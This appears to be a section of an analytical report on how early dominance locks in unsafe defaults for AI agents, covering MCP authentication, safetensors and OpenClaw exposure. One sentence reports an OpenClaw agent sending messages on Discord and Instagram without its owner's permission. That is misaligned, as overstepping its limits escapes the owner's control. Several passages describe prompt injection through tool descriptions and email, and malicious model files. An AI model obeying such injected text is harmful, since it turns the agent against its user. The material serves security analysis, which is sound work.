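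An agent that migrates a customer's data could also carry over unsafe permissions. If someone asks it to reproduce an existing set-up exactly, it will recreate every connection and permission, including those that nobody should have granted. Easy migration helps a safer product only if the customer reviews those permissions during the move.

### Why the vendor leaves the default alone

Changing a default can break what other companies have built on it. Suppose an agent platform starts requiring approval for certain actions, and 2% of the tools connected to it stop working. If a typical business uses 20 tools and the failures are random, about a third of businesses lose at least one. Those businesses complain to the vendor the same day, but customers who avoid an attack next year because of the change won't know that it helped them.

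A vendor can avoid most of these complaints by giving the safer default only to new customers. But that leaves existing customers exposed, and a vendor with a large early lead has many of them.

Microsoft let Windows programs routinely use administrator rights for many years, and by the time it changed this default, many programs depended on it. From 2007, Windows Vista asked for approval before a program could use those rights. Older programs triggered constant warnings and users complained, so Microsoft reduced the number of warnings in Windows 7 two years later. Developers gradually rewrote their programs to work without the rights.

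Users could change the setting, but experiments with search engines suggest that most people keep the default. The average user may become even less likely to change it as a product spreads. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues noted in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that most growth in networked computers came from ordinary consumers, so the average user's skill was falling. Early users of an AI agent may know how to restrict its access, but most of the next hundred million won't. A default that did little harm among early users can therefore become dangerous even if it stays the same.

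Customers would put more pressure on vendors if they could see which products were safe. Anderson explains why they often can't reward quality with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, which contains 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers realise that only bad cars remain, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor that spends heavily on making an agent safe may be unable to charge for the added safety.

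Independent evaluation can fail to solve this when vendors pay the evaluator. Under a certification scheme called the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the laboratories that tested their security products, which encouraged them to look for the most lenient one. Anderson found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the disputed cases he had been involved in, about half a dozen. He also noted that managers often buy from well-known suppliers even when they know the products are poor, because nobody gets fired for it. In AI, that habit would protect the early leader even from rivals that a careful buyer could recognise as safer.

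### How lock-in weakens a vendor's efforts

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) combines several of these problems in one economic model. An AI vendor chooses how easy its product is to inspect (*t*) and how much effort to put into reducing harm (*e*). A business customer then chooses how closely to monitor the product (*m*). If harm follows, a regulator can penalise the vendor if there is evidence of it. Easier inspection and closer monitoring both make such evidence more likely.

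A customer pays for monitoring because the evidence may help it recover some of its loss. Switching costs (*s*) reduce what it can recover, because a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has little bargaining power. In the model, the recoverable share is divided by 1 + *s*. Higher switching costs therefore lead the customer to monitor less, which produces less evidence. This lowers the vendor's expected penalty, so the vendor makes less effort to reduce harm.

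The vendor allows no more inspection than customers or certifiers require, because more would cost money and make penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 minus the vendor's effort, and the best level of effort for society is 0.6, which prevents all harm. The table's second and third rows come from the paper, and the others follow from its equations.

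| Conditions | Monitoring | Effort to reduce harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost too high for any recovery | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Switching cost of 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching cost of 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| No switching cost | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Switching cost of 9, strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Removing lock-in halves the chance of harm, from 0.42 to 0.21. The remaining half comes from weak detection. In this example, outside audits can eliminate the chance of harm, however high the switching cost, if they add as much to the expected penalty as a 42-percentage-point rise in the chance of detection would. So a policy that only made it easier to leave AI vendors would help considerably but leave much of the problem unsolved.

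These numbers are illustrative. The model has one vendor, a single round of decisions and a fixed switching cost, and everyone knows how risky the product is. The customer adopts any product that meets the minimum standard for inspection, however little the vendor does about harm. The vendor therefore never loses sales because of a bad safety record, but for a real company with a billion users, the risk of a damaged reputation may be the main reason to be careful.

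### When dominance makes a product safer

*Safety vs. Performance* (2024), another theoretical study, assumes that an established AI company attracts more attention from the public and regulators than a new one, so it has to meet a higher safety standard to protect its reputation. Making a model safer can reduce its performance on other tasks, so the lower standard for newcomers helps them enter the market and gain ground. Under these assumptions, the market leader is the more careful company.

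A secure lead also reduces the pressure to launch quickly. Suppose that winning a market is worth $10 billion, and that adding proper approval controls to an agent would save its maker $500 million in later losses but delay the launch by three months. In a close race, the delay might lower the company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which costs it $1 billion, so it launches without the controls. A company far ahead of its rivals might lose only one point, worth $100 million, and would do better to wait. Geer and colleagues, who were harsh critics of Microsoft, acknowledged that it had recently begun to delay products for security reasons. They took this as evidence of monopoly, since Microsoft alone no longer needed to ship on time.

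A dominant vendor can also fix many systems at once. Windows XP shipped with its firewall switched off. In 2004 a free update turned it on by default for millions of people, including many who had never heard of a firewall. A small rival could not have protected as many people by offering a safer system.

An unsafe default can survive after the vendor fixes it because customers may not install the update. The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, used a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months. Geer and colleagues explain that many users didn't understand patches, while operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without long testing. Hosted AI services avoid this problem because the provider updates its own computers, but agents that run on customers' machines still face it.

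Central repair also works better for unsafe defaults than for hidden flaws, because the vendor at least knows what its defaults are. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. Defenders who put in ten million hours find about 10,000, so the chance that they have found the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson's paper says 10%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

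Early dominance can entrench safe defaults in the same way it entrenches unsafe ones. When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, each iPhone app ran in a restricted area with limited access to other apps' data. Developers had to write their programs to work that way from the beginning, so the restriction didn't break a large stock of older apps. Windows, by contrast, had many older programs that relied on administrator rights. An agent platform that starts with narrow permissions could similarly lead toolmakers to build only what those permissions allow. A safe default can also serve its owner's commercial interests, as Apple's control over apps both protected users and helped the company collect a commission on sales.

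A dominant vendor has less reason to fear for its reputation when its customers can't easily leave. The wave of ChatGPT deletions in March 2026 gave OpenAI reason to worry, but the same bad publicity would be less of a threat to a company whose agent runs a customer's payroll, mail and accounts. Reputation therefore gives a vendor the strongest incentive to be careful while its product is popular but easy to leave. As customers become more dependent, the vendor could lose much of that incentive even if its market share stays the same.

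### When everyone runs the same system

A dominant vendor, even a careful one, creates a danger that several competing vendors would not. Geer and colleagues argued that a society in which nearly every computer ran Windows was like a country that grew one crop. If one computer breaks down at random, another can take over, but extra computers don't help if the same attack works on all of them. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much" about their targets. An unsafe default is especially helpful to an attacker because it is the same on every machine where nobody has changed it.

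To increase diversity, the report suggested that no operating system should account for more than half of the computers in a critical industry, and that governments should require systems to work together so that users could mix them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case, published the report, so the report's attacks on the company call for some caution. The argument about shared failure doesn't depend on those attacks. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* called the report prescient in many ways, because Microsoft had become a huge target for hackers.

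Dividing users among several AI platforms lowers the chance that everyone suffers harm at once, but it doesn't make attacks rarer. Suppose each platform has a 10% chance every year of a failure that harms all its users. If one platform serves everybody, on average a tenth of users suffer harm each year. If two platforms that fail independently serve half each, the average is still a tenth, but the chance that everyone suffers harm in the same year falls from 10% to 1%.

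Now suppose that the single platform's vendor uses its wealth and secure position to cut the annual chance of failure to 4%, while two struggling rivals would each stay at 10%. The single platform harms a smaller share of users on average, but the chance of a total failure is four times as high. On these figures, two platforms are better only if harming everyone at once is more than six times as bad as harming half. That seems unlikely for a chat assistant that gives poor advice, but it could easily be true of agents that run hospitals' or banks' computer systems. If half of a country's hospitals fail, the other half can take in some of their patients, which is impossible if they all fail together.

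The calculation assumes that the two platforms fail independently, but competing AI products may not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that agents built on the same models tend to make the same mistakes, and recommends that companies check an agent's work with a model from a different family. Rival agents can also share a weakness if they connect to outside tools through the same protocol. A limit on any one vendor's market share, like the one Geer and colleagues proposed, would not remove an unsafe default that every vendor had adopted.

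## Did the standard way of connecting AI agents to tools lock in weak security?

If an early lead has locked in weak security anywhere in AI, MCP is the most likely case. Many rival agents now use it to connect to tools. Its first version did not require tools to check who was using them, and developers had built thousands of MCP servers before the rules on access were complete.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to move a dental appointment to Thursday. The assistant's application contacts the calendar's MCP server, a program that passes requests from AI applications to the calendar service. The server returns a list of its tools, perhaps one that finds events and one that moves them, with a short description of each. The language model can use these tools from their descriptions, without being taught how that particular calendar works. It picks the tool that moves events and fills in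 the appointment and the new time. The application sends this request to the server, which changes the calendar and returns a confirmation.

Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 services could take 1,000 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but it takes only 110 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), one for each application and each service. Each application or service that adopts MCP therefore makes it more useful to the others. The maintainers' July 2026 release announcement put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a fourfold rise within the year.

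MCP servers can be local or remote, and the two carry very different risks. A local server runs on the user's computer, where the AI application starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs on the internet, so strangers can find it and send it requests.

### From no rules to optional rules

MCP began mainly as a way to connect local programs, which helps explain why the first version required no authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the rules for remote servers developed after that. Most of the rules concern OAuth, which lets a user approve access on a login page and gives the application a limited token instead of the user's password.

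| Date | Event | Effect on access to remote servers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | No authentication requirement |
| March 2025 | First authorization rules | OAuth becomes the prescribed method of controlling access |
| June 2025 | Revision | Servers must reject tokens meant for other services |
| November 2025 | Revision | Applications get a better way to identify themselves to login services |
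| December 2025 | Anthropic transfers MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation | None |
| 28 July 2026 | Revision that breaks compatibility | Stricter login checks |

Sources conflict on whether OAuth is compulsory. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, writes that the June 2025 revision mandated it for all hosted servers that serve several customers. But the text of that revision describes authorization as "OPTIONAL" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers kept that word in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025) and the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026).

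The specification's strict rules apply only if a developer chooses to control access. For example, a server that uses OAuth must check that each token was meant for it. A server with no login at all still complies with the specification.

There are good reasons to leave authorization optional. A server that gives out public weather forecasts doesn't need to identify its users. A local server normally takes requests only from the application that started it, and the specification advises against using the OAuth rules there.

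The unsafe default comes from the tools that developers use to build and publish remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) argues that the official quick-start command produces a web server without authentication unless the developer adds it. Popular hosting services then give that server a public address without requiring a login to use it. A developer who accepts the defaults at each step ends up with a tool that anyone on the internet can use.

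### How many servers are open

Zhou and colleagues looked for remote servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that was not an MCP server.

Padilla combined eleven sources, including those two search engines, code-sharing sites and directories of MCP servers. In four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and ran security tests on 414 of them. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

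| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers behind the OAuth figure | 7,973 | 414 |
| Without OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% |
| With no credential of any kind | 40.55% | about 23%, in one scan of 464 |

Zhou and colleagues' figure of 40.55% counts only servers open to everyone, while Padilla's 91.8% counts all servers without OAuth. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 30.45% of servers used OAuth and another 29% used a fixed token or key, a secret that works much like a password. Adding the servers with fixed keys to the open ones gives 69.55% without OAuth, which is the figure to compare with Padilla's.

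The remaining gap of 22 points could come from the choice of servers. Padilla could not test 226 of the 640 servers. Some rejected every request, and a well-protected server should reject requests from unknown senders. Others had gone offline or sent replies that the tests could not handle. If all 226 had used OAuth, the share without it would have been 380 out of 640, or 59%. Padilla's method may have missed even more protected servers, since a server had to accept the opening message to be counted among the 640.

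Padilla later calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated servers", but many of them required a key. Only the third scan counted tools that anyone could use without a credential, and it found them on 106 of 464 servers. By that measure, Padilla's servers were less exposed than those in the larger study. A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and two-fifths of the remote servers that researchers could find in 2026 were completely open.

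Many of these would have been little use to an attacker. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer system that somebody had mistakenly published without a login. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

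Padilla's repeat scans also suggest a lot of experimentation, because 193 of the 464 servers in the third scan (42%) were gone three days later. But only 9 of the 41 servers with the most severe ratings (22%) had disappeared, so the most dangerous servers may be the ones people depend on. Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions indicated that they could run commands on the host computer.

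### What a login does and does not fix

Servers that use OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one login flaw in each, 325 in total. On 114 of the servers, an unknown application could register itself and choose where the login service would send proof of the user's approval. An attacker could use this to trick users into granting access to their accounts.

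This weakness stems partly from MCP's success. A server becomes more valuable when it works with applications its developer has never heard of, and automatic registration is the easiest way to let them connect. About 46% of the OAuth servers in the study advertised support for it. Zhou and colleagues tested only those servers, because the others would have needed manual registration, so the results don't cover the security of the remaining 54%.

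A hosting platform can change the default for everyone who uses it. Smithery, for example, puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts. Sohail tried to reach 179 remote servers in June 2025, and 76 responded. Of the 56 hosted by Smithery, 53 required a login, none were open and three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven let anyone list their tools. Sohail cautions that security-minded developers may prefer Smithery, but that can hardly be the main reason for the difference, because Smithery adds the login itself.

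The samples are small, but the mechanism is clear enough. Smithery's customers did not need to understand OAuth, and nobody had to change MCP.

Requiring a login protects a server's owner from strangers, but it hinders some checks that protect an agent's user from that owner. A malicious server can hide instructions to the AI model in its tool descriptions, and outsiders can scan for these only if they can read the descriptions. Logins kept Sohail's scanner out of 63 of the 76 servers.

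### The dispute over starting local programs

A different argument concerned how local servers start, before any tool runs. An AI application starts a local server by running a command from its settings. In April 2026 the security company OX Security described this part of MCP as a critical design flaw in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. The official software kits run the command without first checking that it starts a genuine MCP server, and OX argued that every developer who used the kits inherited the risk.

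Anthropic disagreed. After OX contacted the company in January, it replied that the design "does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The developers of two widely used AI toolkits, LangChain and FastMCP, and of the coding tool Cursor also declined to treat it as a flaw in their own products. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as also arguing that the user has to approve the change to the settings. The company left it to developers to check any input that reaches the command.

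Anthropic's argument works well for an application on someone's own computer. Installing a local server means choosing to run another person's program, with the same risks as installing any other software. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user started it. Checking the command more carefully would not make the program it starts trustworthy. The policy adds that the connection to a local server "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants to restrict what the server can do must do so separately.

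OX has a stronger case when a company builds the same kit into a website. If visitors can fill in the settings, they can run commands on the company's computer and approve those commands themselves. OX reported that it had run commands on six companies' live services, and it listed ten recorded vulnerabilities in other firms' products. The developers of three of those products had already released fixes. This is good evidence that developers were making the mistake repeatedly, whoever is to blame.

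OX's estimate of the scale deserves more caution than its tests. OX cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, but a download does not show that anyone used the kit unsafely. Even among the coding tools it called vulnerable, OX found only one, Windsurf, that could be attacked without any action from the user. OX also sells security products, and it announces on the page presenting its findings that those products now detect the problem.

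The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* lists several of OX's proposals, including isolating the commands and adding a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on deliberately. OX also suggested that the kits accept only commands on an approved list.

The approved list looks like the weakest of these ideas. Local servers usually start through general-purpose programs that can run almost any code, so a useful list would have to include those programs. OX itself found a product whose approved list failed to stop the attack. The dangerous mode seems more promising. It would not make any command safer, but it would force a website's developer to notice the risk. Every existing product that builds its commands automatically would need some work to adopt it.

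Anthropic responded to OX by changing its guidance to advise caution, but left the kits unchanged. MCP's maintainers had already addressed a related danger, which was that some applications let people install a local server with one click on a web link and never displayed the command. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring such applications to show the exact command, warn the user and wait for approval, and the maintainers adopted the rule. It required no change to existing servers, which probably made it easier to accept, but a consent box does little to protect a company whose website lets strangers supply the command.

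### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCP's early success did not prevent its maintainers from changing how it works in the revision of 28 July 2026. Previous versions began each connection with an exchange of messages that opened a session. A busy service running on many computers then had to send every later request to the computer that held the session, or share its records among all of them. In the new version, every request carries the information needed to answer it, so any computer can respond. An application that supports only the new version cannot communicate with a server that supports only an old one.

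Developers had asked for this change because it makes large services cheaper and more reliable to run. The maintainers and the biggest adopters accepted incompatibility for the sake of growth, but they did not make a similarly incompatible change to require authentication.

The Model Context Protocol release did tighten the rules for servers that use OAuth. Its list of changes includes a ban on reusing an application's login credentials with a different login service. It also deprecates automatic registration, so developers should stop adding it to new products. The feature still works, however, so the 114 servers on which Zhou and colleagues found the registration flaw did not immediately become safer.

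Compatibility also slows down a change to how applications check login replies. When an application uses several login services, an attacker may try to confuse it about which one has replied. Login services should now include their name in the reply, and applications must check the name if it is there. If a service has not announced that it supports this and sends no name, the application carries on as before. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision, once more services include it.

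The revision also set a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. This gives developers time to prepare and makes removing features a normal part of MCP's development. But a feature that turns out to be dangerous could remain available for a year after the maintainers decide to drop it.

Two of the most disputed defaults stayed the same. Authorization is still optional, and the list of changes contains no new check on the commands that start local servers. For remote servers, Padilla recommends that the kits turn on OAuth by default and let developers switch it off when they don't need it. This would affect new servers without stopping old ones, so the number of servers already in use is a weak reason not to do it. The likelier obstacle is reluctance to make developers' work harder.

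### How far servers have followed

Large cloud providers and toolmakers announced support for stateless MCP within days of its July release, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Most individual servers have been much slower to adopt it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew a random sample of 1,000 remote servers from the official MCP registry. They sent each server one request in the old form and one in the new form on 24 October, and again on 24 November. They used no passwords or keys, so they could not classify servers that required them. In October they could determine which versions 626 servers supported, and 79.7% of these answered only the old form. In November they could do so for 549 servers, of which 72.9% answered only the old form. An earlier study they cite found only 3 of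 188 servers using the new version about four weeks after its release.

The improvement between October and November is smaller than it looks. The number of servers that answered only the old form fell from 499 to 400, but only 27 of the original 499 had added the new form. Another 77 had become unreachable or stopped revealing a version, and five other servers had joined the group. Sixteen of the 27 upgrades came from a single internet domain, so one operator may have made more than half of them.

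Among old-version servers that the researchers could classify in both months, 6.4% upgraded. At that monthly rate, about 45% would still be on the old version a year later. Without the one large domain, the rate was 2.7%, which would leave about 72%. These projections are based on only one month of data, and upgrades may speed up if popular applications stop supporting the old version, but so far the specification gives no date for retiring it.

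Some servers are much further behind. Of the 523 that answered the old form in November, 185 offered a version from before November 2025. Seventeen still offered the original 2024 version, which had no authorization rules.

Newer servers are also part of the problem. At least 80 of the servers that supported only the old form in October first appeared in the registry after late August, at least about a month after the new version came out. Their developers may have followed an old tutorial or started work before the release, and they had little reason to hurry while applications still accepted the old form. Wang and colleagues advise applications that want to reach as many servers as possible to keep accepting it, which is sensible for each application but reduces the pressure to upgrade.

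Browsers kept accepting HTTP for years in the same way. But the new version of MCP does not close the main gap even for those who adopt it, because a server can meet every requirement of the July 2026 revision and still let anyone use its tools.

Lock-in therefore explains only part of MCP's weak security. Old login methods will take years to disappear because applications and servers each rely on the other to keep supporting them. But lock-in doesn't explain why a new server can still start without a login, since the maintainers could change that in the kits, and hosting companies can change it for their own customers, as Smithery did.

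Applications could also refuse to connect to remote servers that don't require authentication. They would lose access to two-fifths of the remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found. Most of the servers without authentication that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, so users might barely notice if applications made an exception for harmless public services such as weather forecasts.

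## When do safer AI alternatives displace an unsafe one that came first?

A safer default can replace an unsafe one, as HTTPS mostly replaced HTTP on the web. AI has had one similar success, in the files that store trained models. Safer versions of the personal agent OpenClaw appeared within two months of its becoming popular, but they have had less success so far.

### Model files that could run code

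A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers save in files so that other people can use it. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saved them with pickle, a tool in the Python programming language for storing almost any kind of object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. Some of these instructions can call a function by name, so an attacker can add a call that downloads and starts a program. Anyone who opens the model then runs that program with their own access to the computer. The model may still work perfectly, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything.

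Python's documentation had warned about this for years. The risk was small while researchers mostly opened their own files, but it became serious once large numbers of people were downloading models from strangers, mainly through the website Hugging Face.

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a more limited format for storing model weights. Each file starts with an index of the name, number type, dimensions and position of every block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format cannot express instructions, so a program that opens the file only reads data. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. Safetensors doesn't protect users from models trained to misbehave, or from the separate program files that come with some models.

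The new format was also faster, which gave people who never thought about security a reason to want it. Because the index shows where each block is, a computer can load the blocks directly, with less copying. Hugging Face reported that loading BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds instead of ten minutes.

### How the default changed

Hugging Face ran the website and also maintained Transformers, a library that many developers use to load models. It first made the library read both formats and load safetensors when a model came in both. It also ran a converter that offered model owners a safetensors copy of their existing files. In late 2023 it made safetensors the library's default format for saving models, so developers who updated the library and changed nothing else published safer files.

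The converter created its own risk because it had to open pickle files to convert them. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could take over the converter and use it to propose tampered versions of other people's models. Conversion also required some work from developers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises them to check carefully that a model performs as well after conversion as before.

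PyTorch took longer to change its own default. In 2022 it added an option to reject pickle files containing kinds of object that weights don't normally need. The option was off by default, so it protected only people who knew to turn it on. Version 2.6 turned it on by default in January 2025. Some older files contained such objects and no longer loaded, so developers had to approve the objects or switch the protection off for files they trusted.

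That April, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that an attacker could bypass the option in versions before 2.6. Hugging Face then made its library reject pickle files on computers with an older PyTorch, while safetensors files still loaded. This gave people who still used pickle another reason to switch to safetensors.

### What remains in the old format

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 22,834 model files in 4,023 Hugging Face repositories, the folders where people publish models. About two years after the first release of the safetensors format, 41% of the files used it, and the study classed the other 59% as unsafe.

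The 59% figure probably overstates the danger. It includes files in ONNX, which stores a model as data instead of Python instructions, and in NumPy's format, for which NumPy turned off pickle loading by default in 2019. It is also a share of files, not models. The converter added a safe copy without deleting the original, so a repository with both files would count as half unsafe even though the Transformers library would open the safe one.

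However, *PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) later found a share that was not much lower, with 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still using pickle. Restricted loading failed for 15% of those, or about 7% of popular models. Their users would have to convert the files, approve the extra contents or accept the risk of unrestricted loading. Nearly all of the best-known open models of the past two years come as safetensors files, so pickle probably survives mostly in older and smaller models.

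### OpenClaw's exposed machines

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, run commands and send messages for them. The developer Peter Steinberger created it as a hobby and called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot for a few days in January 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 196,000 stars (roughly like likes) on the code-sharing site GitHub by 15 February, less than three months after its first line of code.

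Messages reach the agent through a program called the gateway. Anyone who breaks into the gateway over the internet can make the agent do almost anything its owner could. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of visible gateways grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted over 30,000 for the security company Bitsight. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* gives 40,214, but the count on the company's online dashboard kept rising, and within days the news article *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported the new total.

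| Count | Date in 2026 | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 (Censys) | 31 January | Web pages with one of the agent's two earlier names in the title |
| Over 30,000 (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February | Every gateway seen on at least one day, on the usual port only |
| 40,214 (SecurityScorecard) | Early February | Gateways recognised mainly by the icon on their web page |
| Over 135,000 (its dashboard) | February | A running count, updated every 15 minutes |

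The counting method explains much of the difference. SecurityScorecard first searched page titles, as Censys had, and found 24,034 gateways. Searching for the icon raised that count by two-thirds. Several gateways can also share an internet address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 gateways were on only 28,663 addresses. Cruz's total includes people who tried the agent for a day and removed it. The increase from 40,214 to 135,000 within days could be real growth, a broader search or old entries that stayed on the list.

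These counts don't measure the number of agents that anyone could take over. Most of the gateways Censys found still required an access token.

Later counts differ even more. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys data to find 63,070 live gateways on 31 March. It credits public warnings for much of the 53% fall from February's 135,000. But *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found about 500,000, nearly eight times as many. The search behind the lower figure covered only four ports, so it would have missed a gateway that its owner had put behind an ordinary web address. These counts are too far apart to show whether exposure fell or rose.

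### Which settings were defaults and which were choices

SecurityScorecard blamed a default setting, writing that a new installation of OpenClaw accepts connections from every network, including the internet, when it should accept them only from the computer it runs on. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) compared that claim with the code of an early February version. A normal installation accepted only local connections, but the configuration for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, opened the gateway to the network. The project's *Security* page describes the same difference and calls the exception for containers deliberate.

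| Setting | Default in OpenClaw's current documentation | How it could be less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect to the gateway | Only the same computer, or the wider network in a container | The owner opens it to the network |
| Login to the gateway | A token or password | The first versions allowed none |
| Messages from strangers | Most chat apps reply with a code that the owner must approve | The owner lets anyone write to the agent |
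| Commands on the computer | Run without approval | This is already the least restrictive setting |

Many of the gateways were therefore exposed by their users' choice, though the software made that choice tempting. Cruz reports that people who wanted to reach their agent from anywhere rented a server and set the gateway to accept outside connections. An error then blocked them from using the control panel. Some switched off the protection named in the error message. Others put a second program in front of the gateway to forward requests, which made every visitor look like a local user and could remove the login altogether. Where a password was still required, the gateway accepted the single letter "a".

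The project has since closed several of these routes. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway won't start accepting outside connections without a login, and it rejects requests from an improperly configured intermediary program on the same machine. A security check also warns about short passwords.

These fixes helped only people who installed them. Among the gateways whose names SecurityScorecard could read, 78% still used one of the two earlier names, which suggests that they lacked the security fixes of 29 January. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations keep growing after the name had changed. In late February OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater but left it off by default. When OpenClaw later introduced separate permissions for each session, it left existing sessions on their old settings.

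### A default that became less safe

OpenClaw tightened its rules on outside connections but loosened its rule on what the agent may do by itself. An early code change, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, limited agents to an approved list of commands and required them to ask their owner about any others. By April, OpenClaw was describing "YOLO" mode, in which commands run without approval, as "now the default". In May, it called this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The default was the same in November, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

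If an agent asks its owner to approve 100 commands a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the owner spends about 17 minutes a day on approvals. That gives the project a strong incentive to drop the requests.

But a login cannot replace approvals, because an agent that reads its owner's email may follow instructions hidden in a message, even if the attacker has no access to the gateway. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this can happen even when only the owner can write to the agent. It recommends running risky tools in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, but the sandbox is also off by default.

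OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals* introduces a compromise in which a second AI model reviews each command that isn't on the approved list, lets low-risk ones run and refers doubtful ones to the owner. If it referred five of the 100, the owner would spend less than a minute a day on approvals. The project recommends this mode to businesses but doesn't yet make everyone use it: "We are not forcing that switch yet."

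OpenClaw has had many other security problems. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, partly because so many researchers had started looking. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) studied reported weaknesses and found that access control failures were the largest group, at 35.3%. These included permissive defaults and agents that went beyond what their owners had allowed. One user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

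### Safer versions and what they asked of users

NanoClaw, an open-source rival to OpenClaw, appeared within weeks of the first rush to adopt OpenClaw. It has far less code, which makes it easier to check, and it runs agents in containers that can reach only the folders their owner has chosen. NemoClaw, which Nvidia announced in March, runs OpenClaw inside a controlled environment that restricts which files and outside services the agent can use. Existing users should find NemoClaw easier to adopt than a completely different agent because they can keep using OpenClaw.

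Users of the safer product still want remote access, though. By default, NemoClaw accepts only local connections and checks the identity of each new device. NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* explains that owners can turn off the identity check to use a remote control panel in a browser, and warns that this, combined with other changes, could let in anyone on the internet.

A newer version of OpenClaw is not necessarily safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks (55%) on a variant called QClaw succeeded, including 12 of 14 attempts to obtain passwords and other credentials. Ordinary buyers can't run such tests. In February, around the Super Bowl, the company AI.com advertised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw, but according to Willison, visitors to its site could only reserve a username at the time.

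In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published advice based partly on the experience of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) calls the agent's settings "permissive by default" and names NemoClaw as an example of a more secure version. IMDA still expects people to use OpenClaw and focuses on how to do so with less risk. The advice includes keeping the agent off the user's main computer and away from financial transactions, giving it its own accounts, and enforcing approvals through a separate system that the agent can't change. IMDA also cautions that a container may not isolate an agent sufficiently by itself, which matters for NanoClaw too.

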